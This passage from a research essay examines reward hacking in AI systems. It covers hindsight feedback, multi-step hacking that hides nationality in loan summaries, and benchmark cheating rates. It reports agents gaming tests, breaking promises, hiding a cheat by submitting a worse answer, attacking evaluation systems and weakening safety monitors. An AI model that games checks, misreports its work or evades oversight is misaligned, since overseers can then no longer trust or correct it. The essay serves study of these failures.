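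Developers could distinguish the two failures by giving the planner a correct forecast of the harm and checking whether it changes its plan. They could also compare the planner's own forecast with what happened. A low score that the planner did not predict points to an error in its world model. But a planner that ignored the theft may have predicted every camera picture correctly. To learn whether it also predicted the theft, developers would need the honest reporter that Christiano and colleagues were trying to train.

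## Training on later outcomes instead of first impressions

People who rate an AI's work can fail to predict the harm it will do, just as a planner with a poor world model can. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like the ones they preferred. Raters often have to guess an answer's consequences, so an AI can get a better rating by making them expect a good outcome, whether or not one follows.

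Hindsight feedback is a rating that people give after seeing what an action led to. It lets the rater consider later consequences but doesn't make the AI itself plan further ahead. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such feedback makes AI advisers more honest. Real outcomes can take months and may hurt people, so the researchers simulated them. After each conversation, a language model predicted how the user would act on the advice and what would happen as a result. The rater saw this prediction before judging the advice.

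### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a customer talks to a chatbot until step k and then acts for N more steps. The customer's utility is

U = Σ γ^t · r(s(t), a(t); θ), summed over t = k, …, k + N

where s(t) is the state of the world, a(t) is what the customer does, θ stands for what the customer wants, r is the resulting reward, and γ discounts later rewards. The advice has two different expected utilities, depending on whose beliefs about the world supply the probabilities:

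- The foresight value uses the customer's beliefs after the conversation.
- The hindsight value uses the beliefs of the AI's world model, which designers can keep independent of the advice by leaving the conversation out of the model's input.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but the shop's only television lacks it. Buying an unsuitable television is worth −1, buying a suitable one at the best price is worth 1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot claims that the television has 8K and the customer believes this with probability q, the foresight value of buying it is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. When the customer is 95 per cent sure, that value is 0.9. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, and the value is 0. Training on foresight therefore favours the lie, and a more convincing lie has a higher value.

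If the world model gives only a 10 per cent chance that the television has 8K, the hindsight value of buying it is −0.8, however convincing the chatbot was. The conversation still affects what the customer buys, as advice should, but it no longer affects how good the purchase appears. The world model may be wrong about some products, and the chatbot could learn to recommend the ones the model overrates, but it cannot make those errors bigger through its choice of words.

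Raters who see N steps of an outcome can still miss what happens later. Liang and colleagues prove that this changes the difference in value between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 points when N is 0, about 3.1 when N is 10, and less than 0.05 when N is 50. The theorem covers outcomes that come too late for the rater to see, but not false ones. In the SmartVault, fifty days of video from a camera with a photograph in front of it would tell a rater no more about the diamond than one day would.

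### Chatbots that give advice

The advisers were two small language models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, predicted the outcomes and compared the advisers' service. The researchers used three settings: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. Each conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features. The adviser had access to all the features, while the customer had to ask about them. Each setting had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and a separate test set of 1,200 examples.

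The researchers scored the customer's true utility as in the television example. The score for a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable option was available for $800 scored 0.8.

The Llama-2-7B shopping adviser trained with PPO on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. Another version was trained on "partial hindsight" ratings, given after the rater learned whether the chosen product met the customer's needs. Its ratings stayed high, and average utility rose to 0.18. The gap between ratings and utility was larger with PPO, which keeps generating new answers during training, than with a method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons. With Llama-3-8B, training on immediate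 ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings, while training with hindsight improved utility.

The researchers then tested two versions of the Llama-3-8B shopping adviser on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and could return it. All participants gave a second rating.

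| Average result | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first ratings would have found almost no difference between the chatbots and might have chosen the worse one. But the study made hindsight unusually easy, because participants learned the truth within minutes from a source the chatbots could not influence. The chatbots had also written their replies in advance, so they could not adapt to the participants.

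To check whether Llama-3.1-70B was a fair substitute for human raters, the researchers compared its preferences with those of 30 people in each of ten scenarios. It agreed with the majority in all ten. But this is a small sample, and a model that agreed with the majority only 75 per cent of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of matching all ten.

Training on shopping conversations also changed how truthful the models were on other tasks. On TruthfulQA, a test built to provoke false answers, models trained with hindsight were more accurate than those trained on immediate ratings. On another set of tests, TrustLLM, Llama-3-8B's average score for avoiding made-up information was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight. Its score for flattering users, where lower is better, changed less, from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate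 ratings and to 0.667 with hindsight. These results suggest that the models learned something more general than how to describe products, but they don't show whether the models came to value the truth or only learned that raters tend to discover falsehoods.

Liang and colleagues also describe a failure by an adviser trained with partial hindsight. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The adviser recommended the $950 model and said it was the only suitable one. The customer bought it, for a utility of 770/950, or about 0.81. With partial hindsight, a rater would learn that the dishwasher had the right racks but not that a cheaper one did too, and so would have no reason to mark the adviser down. With "oracle hindsight", the rater gets all the information and would see the cheaper model. The shopping experiment could provide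 this because a table listed every feature of every product.

### The objection from multi-step reward hacking

Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA, a method that rewards each action immediately and relies on an overseer's foresight. They object to hindsight feedback. They regard flattering a customer as single-step reward hacking and accept that hindsight may reduce it. But they worry that hindsight feedback encourages multi-step reward hacking, because an agent that earns approval from later outcomes has a reason to prepare for those outcomes in ways the overseer doesn't understand. In this respect, hindsight feedback resembles a longer optimisation horizon.

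They base this partly on an experiment with fictional loan applications. A language model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or refused the loan based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

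With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. One application, from a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, was labelled "accept" in the data. The model's summary described the teacher's finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the new summary described the margin as extremely low and in need of careful consideration. The monitor penalised neither summary.

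MONA prevented multi-step reward hacking when a language model judged the summary directly. The researchers then tried approval that depended on outcomes. A frozen model, which training did not change, read each summary and made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision determined the summary's approval. The agent had no incentive to coordinate with its own later decisions, but it could still influence the frozen model's. It learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. Multi-step reward hacking returned, even though each action was still rewarded only by its own approval.

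Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways for an overseer to decide on approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| What the overseer does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and whether the action would help | The agent learns only strategies that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent can try to make a bad action look useful |
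| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment and looks at the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The incentives are nearly those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
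| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect that predicting an action's usefulness will often be the best choice. This would not stop an adviser from flattering its raters, so they would combine it with methods against single-step deception, such as scalable oversight, which helps people judge work they could not judge alone.

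The hindsight experiments come closest to the case where the overseer finishes the task in a simulator. In them, a simulated customer acts on the advice, and a world model supplies the result. An adviser's purpose is to influence the customer's choice, so designers cannot simply forbid that influence.

### Can the AI influence the outcomes that raters see?

Liang and colleagues keep the world model separate from the conversation, so an adviser cannot change the predicted outcome of a given purchase by describing the product more attractively. Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, argue that an agent can influence the outcome by influencing whoever or whatever completes the task.

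The shopping and loan experiments are consistent with each other. In the shopping experiment, success meant meeting the customer's needs, which depended on facts about the products that the adviser could not change. In the loan experiment, the measure of success was biased because it rewarded decisions that followed nationality. Seeing a later outcome helps a rater who has been misled about the facts, but not if the outcome is a poor measure of what people want. In that case, training on the outcome also gives the agent a reason to pursue that measure indirectly.

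Whether hindsight would protect the vault depends on what the rater sees later. Suppose guarding the diamond keeps it safe 80 per cent of the time, but a thief always takes it if the vault relies on the photograph instead. An inspector who visits later always notices a missing diamond, but the planner can forge the inspector's report. Raters give 1 if the diamond seems safe and 0 if it doesn't.

| Plan | Average rating from the first night's video | Average rating from the later report | Average rating if the rater knew where the diamond was |
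|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Put up the photograph | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Put up the photograph and forge the report | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ratings based on the first night's video reward the planner for using the photograph. If the ratings wait for the report, the photograph alone earns no reward, but the best plan is then to combine it with the forgery. Simulating the report instead of waiting for it doesn't help, because an accurate world model predicts a report that the diamond is safe. The last column is the only one in which honest guarding ranks above every kind of tampering.

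The shopping simulation's product table contained the answers needed to fill in the last column. The vault's owners have no such table, and their predictor learns to forecast a video. To show raters where the diamond will be, the owners would need the honest reporter that they don't know how to train.

Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as world models become more accurate, and point out that it can use a capable world model even if the AI is not aligned with human goals. That is plausible when people can check the outcomes being simulated. In the vault example, a more accurate world model would better predict the effects of a forgery, but a rater who saw only the predicted report would still approve the forgery.

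A direct test would combine the two experiments by giving an adviser chances both to mislead a customer immediately and to interfere with the evidence the customer sees later. Researchers would vary how much of the outcome the rating was based on. Heath's experiments with learned approval were a small step in this direction, but the agents trained too briefly to settle the question. Overseers who couldn't recognise a hack would also struggle to provide the examples needed to train that kind of approval.

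### Letting people in the future decide

Some plans take so long that no rater today could judge them, even with a simulation. Christiano and colleagues consider an AI that acquires money and influence on people's behalf, to use once they have worked out what they want. People in the future will understand better than people today whether the AI succeeded. The AI could therefore score each plan by predicting how happy those people would be with the result.

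Manipulating people into being happy may be much easier than succeeding in a competitive economy. Judging outcomes in hindsight does not protect against this manipulation, because it changes the people who do the judging. The cake-baking AI described earlier seizes power to make everyone give its cakes top marks, so its ratings also come from people it controls.

Christiano and colleagues propose having someone other than a future's inhabitants evaluate it. Suppose an honest plan leads to a world its inhabitants rate 0.7, and a manipulative plan leads to one its inhabitants rate 1. Someone from a third possible future, where neither plan was carried out, asks the AI what happens in both worlds, then rates the first 0.7 and the second 0.2. Making the inhabitants easier to please no longer raises the manipulative plan's score. But the evaluator and the inhabitants may want different things,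 and the method works only if the AI answers the evaluator's questions honestly.

This separation goes further than the one in the shopping experiments. There, the world model predicted the outcome independently of the conversation, but the customer who had taken part in it still gave the rating. An adviser that persuaded customers to want a different television could have earned good ratings even in hindsight. It couldn't do so in these experiments because the researchers fixed each customer's requirements in advance, just as the utility formula treats θ as fixed.

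In the fuller proposal, each evaluator has to judge only a small change, rather than understand the distant future all at once. A person today considers the people who might exist tomorrow, depending on what the AI does, and picks the one they would most trust to decide. They might choose a version of themselves who has eaten enough over one who missed a meal. The AI predicts whom that person would pick next, and so on through a long chain. It then takes the action it predicts the last person would like best.

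Small changes can still hide manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement designed so carefully that, five years later, a viewer wants to devote their life to making paperclips. Neither the viewer nor anyone who watched them change would notice anything wrong at the time. As a defence, they suggest averaging the judgments the person would reach after seeing each of many equally likely advertisements. If 99 of these would lead the person to rate a world of paperclips at 0.1 and the manipulative one would lead them to rate it at 1, the average is about 0.11, so the manipulation has little effect on the result.

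The defence assumes that corrupted cases are unusual. If most possible mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, with no sign an observer could recognise, averaging over all of them would treat madness as the normal result of careful thought. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions like those people are adapted to. They also doubt whether an AI could reliably answer all the necessary questions about what might have happened instead, and they regard the whole approach as tentative.

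### When short-term measurements are enough

Many tasks may not require anyone to judge the distant future. Some researchers who study how to detect tampered measurements think that clear, easy-to-make measurements of short-term results could prevent most failures in low-stakes work, where a few actions can't cause a catastrophe. For example, the operators of a power plant could check whether it is generating electricity, and whether the AI in charge has bought electricity elsewhere or hacked the meters. If they found a problem within days, they could correct the AI before much harm built up.

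This approach still depends on accurate measurements, so operators need a way to detect tampering. Comparing several independent readings can help, because a failed attempt at tampering may change only some of them. For example, one camera might show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. If the AI successfully tampers with every reading, there will be no such disagreement to detect.

In the vault, the owners could inspect the diamond each morning instead of waiting thirty days. A photograph would then earn the planner at most a day of false ratings, and training would soon penalize the planner for the loss, without a simulation of the distant future. Daily inspections would help less if the planner could lock the owners out on the first night, because low-stakes measurement assumes that they can still look at the results and act on them.

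Frequent measurement also works poorly where people can recognise success only at the end. Researchers might recognise a complete solution to a hard problem but be unable to tell which of two early drafts is closer to one. An AI working on such a problem could avoid making progress for months without falsifying any measurements.

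## What AI agents do as they become more capable

Many AI models now work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Automated tests often check the result, and an agent can sometimes pass them without doing the task. This is a form of reward hacking, and researchers often call it cheating. If the argument from foresight is right, better planners tend to foresee why a false success is not worth having, so more capable agents should cheat less.

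In most experiments that measure cheating, the run ends when the agent submits its work, so an agent that cares only about passing has no later loss to foresee. It has a reason not to cheat only if it also cares about the task, honesty or what people think of its methods. A low rate of cheating is therefore better evidence about an agent's goals and habits than about how far ahead it plans.

### Comparing models

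The security company Gray Swan (2026) runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests that it pays for itself. One test puts agents in 25 scenarios where they can get a good result without doing the intended task, by exploiting a weakness in the objective or the evaluation. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported the first results, which differed enormously between models:

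| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is more capable than its Opus 5.5 but cheated just as often. Very small differences between rates mean little. Gray Swan's announcement gives rates of 0.7 to 9.5 per cent for five models, excluding GPT-6.2 Astra, so one of the five scored slightly below the figure TechRadar calls the lowest.

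Gray Swan wants cheating rates very close to zero, because agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating at each opportunity, it would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred opportunities.

Other comparisons disagree about the trend. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that more capable reinforcement-learning agents often exploited badly specified rewards more, scoring higher while doing worse at what the designers wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects later results for language models. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of impossible programming tasks, gave the same result, except among Claude models. In *EvilGenie* (2025), cheating fell as Anthropic's reasoning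 models became more capable, but o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more on ambiguous problems. The decline may only mean that models now cheat on harder tasks instead.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill, where an agent has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. According to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat in some runs, with no clear trend as capability increased. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

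*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) suggests that an agent's skill at a task does not determine whether it will cheat. The tasks involve processing data and improving programs, and each has an honest solution as well as shortcuts, such as a stray file that contains the answers. OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9 per cent of the tasks and cheated in 11.8 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent and the detector found no cheating. Among OpenAI's models, o3 was the most successful and the most likely to cheat, whereas Anthropic's newer models succeeded more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and cheated less.

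### Changing one factor at a time

Models from different developers differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show what causes cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner tried to separate the causes in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). They used eight situations in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, an agent has to complete several tasks, but the file that describes one of them is empty. The checking program only checks that the answer is in the right format, so the agent can pass by making up an answer.

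The researchers compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the developer had trained the second model from the first, partly with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second model cheated more in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in programming situations and 43 per cent in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, because the first models sometimes could not get far enough into a complicated task to cheat.

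Thaman found a larger difference between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, cheated in 0.6 per cent of runs, compared with 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning. All of their later training differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But both studies suggest that training which improves reasoning can increase cheating, probably because it rewards whatever passes the check.

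Varying how long a trained model reasons is closer to a test of foresight, because the model's training, and presumably its goals, stay the same. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this with six models. For three of them, the low setting allowed 2,480 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning and the high setting 16,000. All six cheated more at the high setting, although the error bars overlapped for three. The effect also varied with the situation. When an agent could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales, more reasoning made the Claude models less likely to record them, but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to.

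The two Claude models cheated at least as often with no reasoning as at any other reasoning setting. A little reasoning may have led them to reconsider an impulsive shortcut, while more may have helped them find or justify one. But reasoning length is only a rough measure of planning depth, since a model may use the extra text to check its arithmetic or reread the instructions.

Reasoning can also affect how quickly a model learns to exploit its reward. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with a deliberately exploitable reward. Models that reasoned before answering exploited it sooner than models that answered directly, but both eventually exploited it almost as much as possible. With an ordinary reward, the share of answers containing self-praise rose by 22 percentage points in the reasoning model and 11 in the model that answered directly.

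There is less evidence about model size. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. The models' rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious consequences then rose from 28 to 78 per cent. The larger model, GPT-4.1, generalised the cheating to new situations more than GPT-4.1-mini did.

### Longer and harder tasks

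Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, in which each step needed the results of earlier ones. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately in chains of up to four, jumped at five steps and then levelled off. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against something the agent cannot see, such as hidden data. The jump may come from the agent's inability to check its own work rather than from the length of the task.

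In another comparison, Thaman made the tasks harder with more data, misleading files and tighter limits, but left the same shortcuts available. Successful honest solutions now took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models cheated more, including those that had not cheated before:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
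| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increase for each of the two Claude models is too small to be conclusive on its own, but the overall pattern is clear. It matches the vault example, where the photograph became more attractive as honest guarding earned less. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that most models also cheated more as three puzzle games got harder across five levels of difficulty, for example when they had fewer guesses in Wordle.

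A harder task can also make cheating harder. The small models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) cheated less on a difficult set of programming problems than on an easier one, perhaps because they could not make the cheat work.

An agent has no honest way to succeed at an impossible task. AISI once set such a task by mistake, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. Rogero describes a wider pattern in which agents look for another shortcut when one is blocked. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Blocking a shortcut favours honest work only if the honest plan then beats every remaining shortcut, including more harmful ones.

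*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a more hopeful trend. It gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small data-reading program to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller. But in the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

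This gap typically arose because an agent had built each feature separately and the features failed when combined. Most of it did not come from deliberate cheating. The smaller gap in stronger models is therefore mainly evidence of better engineering, and only weak evidence that they avoid false success.

Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap. In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a machine. It wrote a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose between versions by their visible scores, so it kept the table, much as the vault's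 search returned the photograph.

### Agents that foresee disapproval

An agent may cheat because it fails to predict that people would object, or because it gives their objection too little weight. Telling it in advance that they would object helps to show which explanation is right. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in 2025, and Rogero reprints the results. An agent cheated in 80 per cent of runs with the original instructions, and in 80 per cent when they included "Please do not cheat". The rate was 70 per cent with "Please do not reward hack", and 95 per cent when the instructions asked the agent to use only methods the designer likely intended.

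Other instructions have worked better. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly forbade the exact trick, nearly all the models cheated less, and false sales almost disappeared. In the task with the empty file, when models were allowed to skip anything unsolvable, cheating fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 per cent. Some of the earlier cheating may have come from uncertainty about what people wanted.

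A model's written reasoning can show whether it noticed a conflict. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72 per cent of cheating runs by models that showed their reasoning, but these justifications usually presented the shortcut as efficient or practical, which does not show that the model expected anyone to mind. In AISI's tests, some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, raised concerns about prohibited actions and carried them out anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

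A model that predicts disapproval may also hide what it has done. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's testing in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Like the vault planner that jams the door, the model anticipated an inspection and changed its deception to pass it.

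Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, also ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the fifth premise, which concerns the goal a planner uses to score its plans. They took early and late versions of o3 from a training run meant only to improve capability, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described the preferences but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

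Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete a programming task. The researchers recorded how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

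With more reinforcement learning, the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one run, chosen by the researchers as an illustration, the version from late in training recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It also predicted that the grader would fail it if the tests failed. It made the promise, then broke it by using the tool. Better prediction would not have kept it honest, because it had already foreseen the leadership's disapproval.

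The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. Training made much less difference when the documents set users against the leadership, so the model had become more responsive to the grader in particular. An open model that other researchers had trained to cheat also followed the grader more than the original did, with an average effect of 86 percentage points compared with 33.

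These results support Cohen's expectation, which Turner had questioned, that trained agents can come to pursue the source of their reward. But satisfying a grader is a weaker form of this behavior than seizing control of the grader, and released models also receive safety training.

### Why low rates are hard to interpret

None of these studies measures planning depth, and developers usually change a model's capability and its training against cheating at the same time. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. The tests differ, so the two results do not establish how much OpenAI's models improved. Any improvement could come from better foresight, different goals or a trained habit of avoiding familiar tricks.

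Researchers could isolate the effect of foresight by giving the same trained model tasks where cheating helps immediately but causes a loss several steps later, and varying only the delay or the amount of planning. A second version of the tasks, in which the model could prevent the loss by hiding the evidence, would show whether foresight made it honest or only more careful to avoid being caught.

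The test environment also affects how often agents cheat. When Thaman restricted the agents' access to files and made the checks stricter, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as before. Their goals and planning ability were the same, but they had fewer chances to cheat.

Measured rates include only the cheating that evaluators detect. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures show what its review tool found and are not an absolute measure of any model's behaviour. Thaman read 50 runs that the detector had passed and found no cheating. But if about 6 per cent of such runs involved cheating, a sample of 50 would still have a 1 in 20 chance of containing none, so undetected cheating could be almost as common as the 6.5 per cent that the detector found.

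Asking the models does not solve this problem. AISI found that they did not reliably admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models also recognise tests. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference openly in the instructions, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict with users' preferences as a test and wrote the code users would prefer. Partly for this reason, the researchers implanted beliefs through training instead.

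These difficulties may grow as agents become more capable, because stronger agents can find subtler ways to cheat and better ways to hide it. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had weakened the company's safety monitoring. If agents can interfere with the systems that detect cheating, a fall in detected cheating may mean that they cheat less often or that evaluators catch them less often.
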